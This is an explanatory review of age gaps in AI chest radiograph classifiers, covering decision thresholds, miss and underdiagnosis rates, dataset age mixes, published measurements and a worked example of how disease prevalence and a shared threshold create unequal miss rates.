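# Age gaps in AI reading of chest radiographs: how large they are and what causes them

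## How a chest radiograph classifier decides, and how its errors are counted by age

A chest radiograph is an X-ray image of the lungs, heart and ribs. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes chest radiography as the most common imaging examination in the world. Doctors use it to look for problems such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and broken ribs. Over the past decade, researchers have trained AI classifiers to detect these findings, and the classifiers now match radiologists on several of them. But a classifier with good average accuracy can still perform very differently across groups of patients. Some of the largest differences are by age, with classifiers missing disease at very different rates in young adults and in people over 80. Researchers disagree about the reasons, and much of the disagreement depends on how a classifier decides whether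 a finding is present and which errors a study counts.

### From image to answer

Suppose a 30-year-old woman has a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Her radiograph starts as a large file. The median training image in the Vietnamese dataset that Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) describe in *VinDr-CXR* measures 2,788 by 2,446 pixels. Classifiers work on much smaller copies. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, less than one per cent of the pixel count of the median VinDr-CXR image.

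A neural network then turns the small image into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises what the network has extracted. How the representation becomes a score depends on the type of model. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used a supervised classifier, which learns from images with yes-or-no labels. Its last layer takes a weighted combination of the numbers to produce a score between 0 and 1 for each label.

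Yang and colleagues mainly tested CheXzero, a foundation model that learned from radiographs paired with radiologists' written reports, without disease labels. To get a score for pneumonia, the user supplies two sentences, "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". The model represents the image and both sentences as vectors. The score rises as the image's vector becomes more similar to the first sentence's vector relative to the second's.

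Neither design uses age as an input. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues fed their model only the images and used the patients' ages afterwards to sort the results.

If the woman's score for pleural effusion is 0.42, the classifier's answer depends on the decision threshold someone has chosen. At a threshold of 0.4 it reports an effusion, but at 0.5 it misses hers.

### Counting the errors

To see how researchers count such misses, take an invented test set of 1,000 radiographs, 100 of which show a pleural effusion.

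| Classifier's output | Effusion present | Effusion absent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 90 |
| No | 20 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The false-negative rate, or miss rate, uses only the left column, where the classifier missed 20 of 100, or 20%. The sensitivity is the other 80%, which it caught. The false-positive rate uses only the right column, where it wrongly flagged 90 of 900, or 10%. The specificity is the other 90%.

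An age comparison repeats the count within each age group. If 10 of the 100 effusions are in patients aged 18 to 40 and the classifier misses 4 of them, the miss rate in that group is 40%. If 40 are in patients over 80 and it again misses 4, the rate there is 10%, and the age gap is 30 percentage points. The calculation includes only patients who have the finding, so a dataset can contain thousands of young adults but very few who can be used to estimate a miss rate. In a group of ten, a single image changes the rate by 10 percentage points.

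AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, if three radiographs with an effusion score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three radiographs without one score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the image with the effusion scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or 0.78. Halving all six scores keeps their order, so the AUROC is still 0.78, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would miss all three effusions instead of one.

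### The No Finding reversal

Most chest radiograph datasets also have a label called No Finding, for images that show none of the listed findings. For this label, "positive" means healthy, so a false positive is a sick patient classified as healthy, and a false negative is the reverse. Another invented test set has 700 patients with at least one finding and 300 with none.

| Classifier's output for No Finding | At least one finding present | No finding present |
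|---|---|---|
| Yes ("healthy") | 105 | 240 |
| No | 595 | 60 |
| Total | 700 | 300 |

The 105 patients at the top left are ill, but the classifier labeled them No Finding, so they are false positives for that label. Classifying ill people as healthy is called underdiagnosis. Its rate is the false-positive rate for No Finding (105 of 700 ill patients, or 15%) but the false-negative rate for a named finding such as effusion. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured it with No Finding, while Yang and colleagues used both labels, each with its matching rate. Overdiagnosis, classifying healthy people as ill, is measured by the false-negative rate for No Finding (60 of 300 healthy patients, or 20%).

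A high "false-positive rate" for young patients under No Finding means the classifier labelled a large share of ill young patients as healthy, but readers can easily take it to mean false alarms and needless follow-up scans. The two versions of underdiagnosis, missing a specific disease and wrongly predicting No Finding, also count different errors. If a classifier misses a woman's effusion but flags her enlarged heart, she counts as a miss for effusion but not as an underdiagnosis under No Finding.

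Errors can also be counted by the classifier's output instead of the patient's true state. In the table, 105 of the 345 people whom the classifier cleared are ill, which is 30%. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues called this share the false discovery rate and found that it tended to be lower for younger patients than for older ones, whereas their underdiagnosis rates were mostly higher for younger patients. A young patient whom the classifier clears is less likely to be ill because illness is less common among young patients, even though the classifier clears a larger share of the young patients who are ill.

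### Why a miss matters in triage

The focus on underdiagnosis comes from how hospitals might use these systems. In triage, software sorts the queue of radiographs so that doctors see the urgent ones first. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that a patient whom the software wrongly clears drops down the queue and may wait too long for care. They consider this potentially worse than a misdiagnosis, because a misdiagnosed patient still sees a clinician, who can use symptoms and other tests to correct the mistake. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls false negatives the most direct safety concern in triage and screening. False alarms are also a problem because each one takes up a doctor's time, and if the software flags every radiograph as urgent, it no longer sorts the queue.

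### How researchers choose the threshold

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, so researchers need a rule for where to stop. A common one is the Youden index, after William John Youden:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The rule picks the threshold with the highest J. A J of 0 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and a J of 1 means it makes no errors. Yang and colleagues chose their thresholds this way on a validation set, which is a set of images kept apart from those used for the final test. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues instead chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of yes outputs that are correct). They applied one threshold to all groups of patients.

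The two rules can give very different results. The table below shows three possible thresholds for the invented effusion classifier, and its middle row comes from the first table.

| Threshold | Effusions caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Youden index | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 270 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 90 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

For the same model and patients, maximizing the Youden index gives a threshold of 0.5 and a miss rate of 20%, while maximizing F1 gives a threshold of 0.7 and a miss rate of 40%. Miss rates from studies that used different rules are therefore hard to compare directly. Neither rule closely reflects the needs of triage. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, a comparison of cut-off rules for health questionnaires, points out that the Youden index treats sensitivity and specificity as equally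 important. A hospital more concerned about misses than false alarms would want a lower threshold.

Pham and colleagues measured this effect on real images. They kept one model's scores fixed and changed only the thresholds for rare findings, from the F1 rule to a rule that prioritizes catching cases in the worst-served group. On VinDr-CXR, the miss rate for rare findings fell from 47% to 27%, while the model's flags for rare findings rose from about 5 to 39 per 100 studies. These miss rates are imprecise because they rest on only 56 positive cases, but in a far larger test on Boston data, misses also fell, from 87% to 74%, and flags rose from about 6 to 19 per 100 studies.

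### Where the labels come from

Calculating each of these rates requires correct answers to compare with the classifier's. Having doctors annotate images by hand is slow and expensive, so the largest datasets use an automatic labeller, software that turns the radiologist's written report into yes-or-no labels.

The labeller that Irvin and colleagues built for the CheXpert dataset first searches a radiology report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then applies grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one value per label. In one of their examples, pleural effusion is labelled negative because the report rules it out, Fracture is positive because the report mentions old rib fractures, and Pneumonia is uncertain because the report describes a pattern that could come from an infection. If the report does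 not mention a finding, its label stays blank. The rules have to handle phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax", which a cruder program would classify as negative, and labellers do make errors.

The CheXpert labeller assigns No Finding when it labels no disease as positive or uncertain; it has no rule for detecting No Finding directly in the report's text. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues counted uncertain labels as negative and assigned No Finding whenever no disease label was positive. A patient whose report raises only a possible pneumonia therefore counts as healthy under their definition but not under the original one.

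### The datasets and the ages in them

Nearly all the research on age gaps draws on a few public datasets, and five of them recur:

- **MIMIC-CXR** contains 377,110 images of emergency department patients at a Boston hospital, taken between 2011 and 2016. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran two automatic labellers on the reports. No Finding applies to 33% of the studies.
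- **CheXpert** contains 224,316 images from inpatient and outpatient centres at Stanford, taken between 2002 and 2017. Its labels are automatic, apart from small validation and test sets that radiologists annotated. No Finding applies to only 9% of the training studies.
- **NIH ChestX-ray14** contains 112,120 images from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, with labels that text-mining software took from the reports. The hospital admits patients because they have an illness that its researchers are studying.
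- **PadChest** contains 160,868 images from one hospital in Alicante, Spain. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, had physicians label 27% of the images' reports by hand, and trained a neural network on that part to label the rest. It covers 174 findings, against 14 or 15 labels in the American datasets.
- **VinDr-CXR** contains 18,000 images from two hospitals in Hanoi. Radiologists labelled these from the images themselves, three for each training image and five for each test image.

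Yang and colleagues counted the images by age, after leaving out those with missing age, sex or (in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert) race.

| Dataset | Images counted | 0–18 | 18–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 357,167 | 0 | 49,353 | 111,055 | 142,824 | 53,935 |
| CheXpert | 223,458 | 103 | 30,808 | 69,245 | 87,378 | 35,924 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 5,402 | 31,037 | 49,243 | 25,419 | 1,019 |
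| PadChest | 160,736 | 5,529 | 14,033 | 41,406 | 62,206 | 37,562 |
| VinDr-CXR | 5,323 | 1,298 | 874 | 1,390 | 1,501 | 260 |

The datasets differ in patient age. Patients over 80 supply 23% of the images in PadChest but less than 1% in NIH ChestX-ray14, while young adults supply 9% in PadChest and 28% in NIH ChestX-ray14. These differences affect how common each disease appears. *Apples-to-apples* (Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues, 2025) found pleural effusion to be 28 percentage points more common in CheXpert than in the NIH data. Reweighting CheXpert to match the age and sex mix of the NIH patients reduced the difference to 19 points.

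Children account for only about 1.4% of all the images in the table. MIMIC-CXR has none, so the "0–20" group that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report for it appears to consist of people aged 18 to 20. Children are also scarce in other kinds of medical images. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* counted 4,558 children among 489,743 patients in 117 public datasets, under 1%, although children make up about 4% of imaging examinations in seven US healthcare systems.

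The 1,298 VinDr-CXR images in the youngest group are hard to explain, because Nguyen and colleagues say they filtered out paediatric scans. Some of these patients may be teenagers, since *An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement* (2022), which describes a system developed from the same collection, defines adults as patients over 10. Or the ages recorded in the image files may be wrong. The files often have no age at all, and Pham and colleagues found none for 69% of their VinDr-CXR test images. Any result for the youngest VinDr-CXR patients therefore needs caution.

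For the oldest patients, the NIH data is the most limited. It has 1,019 images of patients over 80, but few remain in each diagnostic group once researchers set aside most of the dataset for training and split the rest by diagnosis. The test set that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used had 37 No Finding images from this age group. MIMIC-CXR has far more patients over 80, but the reported share varies. Yang and colleagues put 15% of its images in that group, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues 7%. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used each patient's age at first admission, which understates the age of people who returned years later. That may explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it, and it means that "over 80" does not cover the same patients in the two studies.

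## How large the measured age gaps are

*CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported the first measurements of age gaps. The researchers trained one type of supervised network separately on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH data, and then on all three combined (707,626 images). Each network scored every image for 14 labels, or for the 8 labels shared by all three datasets when trained on the combined data. The researchers set a separate threshold for each label to maximise F1. They trained every network five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

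For each label, they calculated the true-positive rate (another name for sensitivity) in five age groups: 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 and over 80. They then took the difference between the two extremes:

gap = highest true-positive rate of the five groups − lowest true-positive rate of the five groups

The miss rate is one minus the true-positive rate, so the gap in true-positive rate is also the difference in miss rate between the worst-served and best-served ages. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

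| Training and test data | Average over labels | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 24.5 | 9.1 (support devices) | 44.0 (enlarged heart) |
| CheXpert | 27.0 | 8.4 (support devices) | 60.4 (No Finding) |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 41.3 | 18.8 (infiltration) | 100 (emphysema) |
| All three combined | 21.5 | 11.5 (pleural effusion) | 44.4 (No Finding) |

The smallest gap for any label in any dataset was 8.4 points, for support devices, which are hardware such as tubes and pacemakers. The largest was for emphysema, a form of lung damage, in the NIH data, where the classifier caught every case in one age group and none in another in all five runs. The repeated result adds little evidence, because all five runs used the same test images, very few of which came from patients over 80.

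A positive for No Finding means healthy, so the two gaps for that label are differences in overdiagnosis. In CheXpert, the classifier wrongly flagged healthy people at a rate 60 percentage points higher in one age group than in another.

The combined data had the smallest average gap, and the researchers suggest this is because pooling hospitals dilutes the quirks in how each one collects data. But the averages aren't directly comparable, because the combined one covers only the eight shared labels. It leaves out emphysema and several others that contributed to the high NIH average.

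*CheXclusion* also tested whether classifiers do better for a group on the labels for which it makes up more of the cases. Of 33 correlations covering age, sex, race and insurance type, only six passed a strict significance test, and the researchers concluded that a group's share of the cases often does not explain its disadvantage. The link looks stronger for age, which accounted for five of the six, with coefficients between 0.77 and 0.94. Because each correlation used at most 14 labels, even a fairly strong one could fail the test. In MIMIC-CXR, for example, the classifier tended to do better for people over 80 on the findings for which they made up more of the cases.

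### Ill patients called healthy

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used the same type of network to study only the No Finding label, and measured how often it gave that label to people who were ill. This underdiagnosis was most common among patients aged 0 to 20 in MIMIC-CXR and in the combined data, and among those aged 20 to 40 in CheXpert. In the NIH data, the order reversed and patients over 80 had the highest rate.

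The reversal is weak evidence that older patients fare worse at that hospital. The researchers point to the small number of patients over 80 in the test set. Among women in the NIH data, the youngest were again the most underdiagnosed. The No Finding label also means something different in the NIH data, because only seven of the NIH disease labels match those in the other two datasets. A patient whose only finding is a fracture counts as ill in CheXpert, but the NIH labels do not include fractures.

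Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also compared the two kinds of error in their 2021 study. In MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the combined data, the age group with the most underdiagnosis (ill patients labelled healthy) also had the least overdiagnosis (healthy patients labelled ill). The only exceptions were the youngest and oldest patients in the NIH data. A classifier that was simply less accurate for young people would make more errors of both kinds. The researchers concluded that the classifier errs towards labelling patients in some groups healthy, and that random error alone could not produce this result.

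That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't explain the bias. If a classifier gives lower disease scores to young patients, whether ill or healthy, a single threshold will produce this pattern regardless of why the scores are lower.

An age group's underdiagnosis rate under No Finding also depends partly on which diseases its members have. When the researchers looked at the patients whom the classifier had wrongly cleared, grouped by race and sex, they found more lung lesions and fewer pleural effusions than among ill patients in general, apparently because effusions are harder to overlook. A gap between two age groups could therefore exist even if the classifier detected each disease equally well in both.

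### A model that learned from reports

The networks in both studies learned from yes-or-no labels, which might contain mistakes by the people or software that produced them. Yang and colleagues tested whether CheXzero, a model trained without such labels, had the same gaps. CheXzero started from CLIP, a general image-and-text model from OpenAI, and then learned from the radiographs and reports in MIMIC-CXR. The researchers compared patients aged 18 to 40 with patients over 80 in all five datasets.

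The researchers first compared the model with radiologists on the 666 CheXpert test images. Eight radiologists had annotated these images, and three of them served as the comparison. Overall, the model did as well as the radiologists or better, with an AUROC of 0.94 for pleural effusion and 0.92 for both lung opacity and enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the space between the lungs. But its underdiagnosis gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists' for all three findings. The researchers report the same result for VinDr-CXR, a dataset of images from a different country.

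The researchers report a P value of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰³ for the age gap in enlarged cardiomediastinum, which implies far more certainty than 666 images can provide. They estimated uncertainty by resampling the images 1,000 times, and the test probably compared the resampled results for the model with those for the radiologists. If so, more resampling would make the P value even smaller with no new patients. They also averaged the three radiologists' assessments but did no such averaging for the model. Averaging smooths out some of the chance differences between ages that a single reader would show. The comparison suggests that the model's age gap is wider than the radiologists' on the same images, but it doesn't reliably show how much wider.

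The evidence from MIMIC-CXR comes from far more patients. Yang and colleagues measured underdiagnosis, where the model wrongly predicts No Finding, in about 50,000 images from each of the two age groups. It was more common in the younger group. Among women, the difference was about 20 percentage points, with more than 25,000 images in each age group. Overdiagnosis was more common in the older group, as it had been in 2021. The model also missed lung opacity and pneumonia more often in young adults.

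Chance cannot explain a gap of that size in groups this large. However, the image counts match those of the entire MIMIC-CXR dataset, which CheXzero was trained on, so the test appears to include images that the model had already processed together with their reports. This would normally make the model look more accurate than it is, but the effect on the age gap is unclear.

Yang and colleagues report that the disparities stayed consistent in CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray14 and VinDr-CXR, none of which CheXzero had trained on. The 2021 study had found a reversal in the NIH data. CheXzero needs no NIH images for training, so it can be tested on every NIH image of a patient over 80, which was not possible in the 2021 study. The reversal may have been an accident of that study's very small test group, although the two studies also used different models.

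Yang and colleagues found gaps similar to CheXzero's in a second foundation model, KAD, which adds structured medical knowledge to its training. They tested KAD on MIMIC-CXR for four findings: atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), enlarged heart, pleural effusion, and other abnormalities of the pleura (the membrane around the lungs). They also compared CheXzero with a supervised network of the 2021 type that had almost the same AUROC for No Finding (0.84 against 0.85). CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR test images, but the supervised network generally had smaller ones on the other four datasets, so training without disease labels did not reliably reduce the gaps.

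### The 48 findings in PadChest

The study's largest set of age gaps comes from PadChest, whose many labels include findings that the other datasets lack. Yang and colleagues used only the 39,053 images that physicians had labelled by hand. They kept the 48 findings that appeared in more than 100 of these images, that the model detected with an AUROC of at least 0.7, and that an expert radiologist had rated as highly important.

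For 45 of the 48, the miss rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80 differed by more than 20 percentage points. The widest gap, 100 points, was for tracheostomy tubes, which help a patient breathe through an opening in the neck. Very likely, one of the two age groups included very few patients with these tubes.

The AUROC requirement removed findings that the model could barely detect, so the gaps are not simply the result of a model guessing. It also limits the 45 gaps to about a quarter of PadChest's labels, the ones on which the model works reasonably well. The minimum of 100 images applies to patients of all ages together. Young adults supply 9% of PadChest images, so a finding that just met this minimum would have around nine images from them if it were equally common at every age, and fewer if it mostly affected older people.

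The article's text gives the sizes of the gaps but not their direction, and the only finding it names in the age comparison is tracheostomy tube. The gaps in 45 findings are evidence that the model's misses depend heavily on age, but not that it misses all 45 more often in young adults. The direction could easily vary between findings, since a tube, a calcified artery and a pneumonia look different on a radiograph and tend to occur in different patients.

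### Newer models and rare findings

Later studies have found age gaps in other foundation models. In *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, a 2025 conference abstract, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues tested three, Rad-DINO, CheXagent and a model from Google, on 1,304,022 radiographs. The task was to separate normal images from abnormal ones, which is similar to No Finding. They classified the images first by comparing each image's representation with those of typical normal and abnormal cases from a demographically balanced set, and separately by training XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on the representations.

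XGBoost was much more accurate, raising AUROC for frontal images from 0.83–0.87 to 0.95–0.97, depending on the model. Yet age produced the widest gaps under both methods, up to 27.8 points for underdiagnosis and 29.8 points for overdiagnosis between the best-served and worst-served groups. The age gaps were especially wide under XGBoost. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-ray Image Classification* (2025) tested four models related to CLIP on a selection of NIH images balanced by age and sex. Here too, further training on radiographs improved accuracy, but significant age and sex gaps remained.

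For rare findings, miss rates are high at every age. Pham and colleagues measured how often a standard network, trained without any remedy, missed the rarest labels in two datasets. In MIMIC-CXR, where these were 13 of the 40 labels, the network missed 86% of cases overall and 95% in the worst-served age group. In VinDr-CXR, it missed 67% overall and 82% in the worst-served age group.

The VinDr-CXR figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 100%. Four other training methods, with thresholds chosen by the same rule, gave miss rates between 55% and 76% for the worst age group. In MIMIC-CXR, which had 2,889 rare positive cases compared with 56 in VinDr-CXR, the same four methods all gave 98%. A model that misses 86% of cases overall leaves little room for an age gap, since no group can miss more than 100%. The 9-point difference in MIMIC-CXR therefore does not show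 that age matters less for rare findings.

### Children

The studies above mostly compare adults. Researchers who test adult-trained models on children find large drops in accuracy, and sometimes errors in the opposite direction.

For *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, researchers trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on four adult datasets, then tested them on healthy adults and healthy children. Among the adults, false alarms followed no consistent pattern by age. Among children under 11, false alarms were more common at younger ages (a correlation of −0.93), whichever dataset the classifier was trained on. Microsoft Research, whose staff took part in the work, puts the error rate as high as 50% for children under about one year old.

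The classifier overdiagnoses children, and adjusting the contrast of their images to match the adult ones did not fix this. The cause is more likely anatomical, since a healthy infant's heart takes up more of the chest than a healthy adult's. Among young adults in MIMIC-CXR, the problem is underdiagnosis, with too many ill patients labelled healthy.

Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, adapted six foundation models and two conventional networks to adult images from VinDr-CXR, then tested them without further training on PediCXR, a collection of children's radiographs. They scored each model by its average AUROC over five labels, including pneumonia and tuberculosis.

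| Model (only the final layer trained) | AUROC, adults | AUROC, children | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 92.0 | 79.3 | 12.7 |
| RAD-DINO | 92.3 | 79.2 | 13.1 |
| BiomedCLIP | 85.4 | 75.0 | 10.5 |
| DINOv2 | 83.4 | 57.2 | 26.2 |
| BioViL-T | 80.7 | 39.2 | 41.4 |

Every model scored more than 10 points lower on children than on adults, whether the researchers trained only its last layer or the whole network. BioViL-T, which had learned from medical images and text, fell below 50, the score that guessing would give. Retraining whole networks on the adult images raised the average score on children from 61 to 69, though some models got worse.

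Part of the drop may come from differences in equipment or labelling rather than age, because the adult and child images came mainly from different datasets. Inácio and colleagues say that they cannot separate these effects. One radiologist labelled each PediCXR image, while three labelled each adult training image. Some childhood findings also had few positive cases. The study shows that a model that works well on adults may not work well on children, but it does not show how much of the drop comes from children's anatomy.

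The youngest children seem to be the hardest cases for other tasks too. The review *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* describes a study of software that traced the outline of the lungs. Training on children's images instead of adult ones made a large difference for the youngest of three age groups and almost none for the older two.

### Age compared with sex and race

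Age gaps are consistently larger than sex gaps. The averages in *CheXclusion*, again in percentage points, show by how much.

| Data | Age | Sex | Race | Insurance type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 24.5 | 7.2 | 22.6 | 10.0 |
| CheXpert | 27.0 | 6.2 | – | – |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 41.3 | 19.0 | – | – |
| All three combined | 21.5 | 4.5 | – | – |

Age gaps were also generally larger than sex gaps in PadChest. Yang and colleagues found age gaps above 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings, while the largest sex gap was 24 points, for multiple nodules. Age gaps were also the largest in LLaVA-Rad, a model that writes whole reports instead of answering yes or no. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), the model's original gaps by race, age and sex were in a ratio of roughly 2 to 6 to 1.

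Some of this difference comes from how *CheXclusion* grouped patients. It compared two large groups for sex, but for age it compared the best and worst of five groups. Even if a classifier worked equally well for everyone, random variation would make the highest and lowest of five measured rates about twice as far apart, on average, as two measured rates. The age groups are also smaller, which adds more variation. In three of the datasets, the average age gap was three to five times the sex gap, well beyond this effect. In the NIH data, it was only 2.2 times as large, about what random variation could produce.

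Yang and colleagues compared two age groups at the ends of the adult range and left out everyone between 40 and 80. Researchers have no equivalent choice when they measure sex gaps. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) instead measures each group against the largest one. The same model would have a different age gap under each definition, so gap sizes can be compared within a study but only loosely between studies.

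The evidence that gaps are larger for age than for race is much weaker. In MIMIC-CXR, the average gap was 24.5 points for age and 22.6 for race, and the widest race gap, for pneumonia, was as large as the widest age gap, for an enlarged heart. Random variation may have inflated the race gaps more than the age gaps, because the race comparison had six groups, one of which supplied only 0.3% of the images. For rare findings in the same dataset, Pham and colleagues found a slightly higher baseline miss rate in the worst-served race group (96.0%) than in the worst-served age group (94.9%). Chavoshi and colleagues found the widest gaps for age in all three of their models. Most of the evidence shows the largest gaps for age, but it comes largely from American hospitals because few datasets record race.

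### Which ages the classifiers miss

Researchers agree much less about which age groups fare worse. When underdiagnosis is measured with the No Finding label, it usually affects young patients most, as it did in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the combined data in 2021, and again for CheXzero in MIMIC-CXR. For individual findings, the evidence is mixed. *CheXclusion* counted the disease labels for which each age group's true-positive rate fell below the median of the five groups.

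| Age group | MIMIC-CXR (of 13 labels) | CheXpert (of 13) | NIH (of 14) | Combined (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 20–40 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 40–60 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 60–80 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Over 80 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

In MIMIC-CXR, people under 40 were below the median most often and people aged 60 to 80 least often. In CheXpert, people over 80 fared as badly as young people. In the NIH data, people aged 60 to 80 were below the median most often, and young adults fared best.

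These counts are a rough measure. Two of any five groups normally fall below the median, so a group with no real disadvantage would be below it for about 5 of 13 labels, and seven is not far above that. The counts also treat a one-point gap the same as a fifty-point gap. The table does show that classifiers don't miss every disease more often in younger people. Even in MIMIC-CXR, where the tendency is clearest, the youngest group was at or above the median for 6 of the 13 diseases.

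Some of the disagreement may arise because classifiers perform worse at both ends of the age range than in the middle. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports lower performance for younger and older patients, and better performance for the groups that supply most of the images. The CheXpert counts fit this pattern, since people aged 40 to 60 had the fewest labels below the median. Comparing young adults with people over 80 would understate such a pattern. If a classifier missed 40% of cases in both groups and 20% in everyone between them, the comparison would show no gap.

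## The view that prevalence and a shared threshold produce the gap

In the public datasets, young patients are more often healthy than old ones, and a classifier can learn this from its training data along with the signs of disease. If it does, it will give a young patient a lower disease score than an old patient whose radiograph shows equally strong signs, and a shared threshold will miss disease in a larger share of the young patients who have it. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022), a letter to *Nature Medicine*, argued for this kind of explanation. The journal had published the underdiagnosis study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues the year before.

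### Three differences between patient groups

The letter names three ways patient groups in these datasets may differ. A population shift is a difference in who the patients are. For example, most are White, and their ages vary widely. A prevalence shift is a difference in how common each disease is. An annotation shift is a difference in how often the labels are wrong, as when doctors overlook disease more often in one group.

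Under population and prevalence shifts, the relationship between image and disease can stay the same for everyone. An effusion looks the same whether it is common or rare in the patient's group, so developers can correct for these shifts by resampling the data, reweighting the training objective or adjusting thresholds. Under annotation shift, the same pattern is labelled as disease in one group and as No Finding in another. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest that relabelling the images may be the only remedy.

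To show that prevalence differs by age, they counted how often the No Finding label applied to women in CheXpert.

| Women in CheXpert with No Finding | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

The prevalence of individual findings also differs by age. Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, set aside the uncertain labels in CheXpert data and found pleural effusion in 28.5% of patients up to age 40, 38.4% of those aged 41 to 60 and 45.6% of those over 60. They attribute the rise to heart disease, kidney disease and cancer, which cause effusions and become more common with age. They argue that such a difference is not in itself evidence of a biased algorithm.

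Bernhardt and colleagues wrote that, with groups this different, the single threshold in the 2021 study should be expected to produce unequal error rates, which would contribute to the high underdiagnosis rate in young patients. They objected that a high underdiagnosis rate can have several causes with different remedies, and that the study could not distinguish between them, but they did not suggest that the classifiers were fair.

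### A worked example

A simple model of the scores shows how a single threshold produces the effect, which the letter does not derive. Suppose 10% of young patients and 50% of old patients have a certain finding. A classifier combines the signs of the finding in each image into one number, x. This number follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0 among patients without the finding, and one centred on 2 among patients with it. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and are the same for young and old, so the finding is equally easy to see at both ages.

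The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding has a higher x than a randomly chosen patient without it. The difference between their x values averages 2, the distance between the curves, and has a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is therefore Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

To turn x into a correct probability, the classifier must also take account of the prevalence, p. Bayes' rule gives the result in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

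log-odds of the finding = 2x − 2 + log(p / (1 − p))

The part 2x − 2 is the evidence from the signs of disease, and the last term is the log-odds of the prevalence. That term is 0 for the old patients and log(1/9) = −2.20 for the young, so a young patient's log-odds are 2.20 lower than those of an old patient with the same signs. This doesn't change the order of patients within each age group, and the AUROC is 0.92 in both.

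A threshold of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0. Setting the formula to 0 and solving for x gives the point at which the classifier starts to say yes:

cut-off = 1 − ½ log(p / (1 − p))

The miss rate is the share of the upper curve below this cut-off, Φ(cut-off − 2). The false-positive rate is the share of the lower curve above it, 1 − Φ(cut-off).

| | Young (prevalence 10%) | Old (prevalence 50%) |
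|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of prevalence | −2.20 | 0 |
| Cut-off on x | 2.10 | 1.00 |
| Miss rate | Φ(0.10) = 54% | Φ(−1.00) = 16% |
| False-positive rate | 1 − Φ(2.10) = 2% | 1 − Φ(1.00) = 16% |
| Share of cleared patients who have the finding | 6% | 16% |

The age gap is 38 percentage points, although the classifier ranks patients equally well in both groups and every probability is correct. For example, an old patient whose image has an x of 1.5 has a 73% chance of having the finding, while a young patient with the same x has a 23% chance. The classifier flags the old patient but not the young one, and its negative result is correct for 77% of young patients with such an image.

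Giving young patients the same cut-off as old patients would reduce the misses among 1,000 young patients from 54 to 16, but raise the false alarms from 16 to 143. Lowering the shared threshold to 20% reduces the miss rate to 28% in the young and 5% in the old, which doesn't close the gap, and raises the false-positive rates to 8% and 38%.

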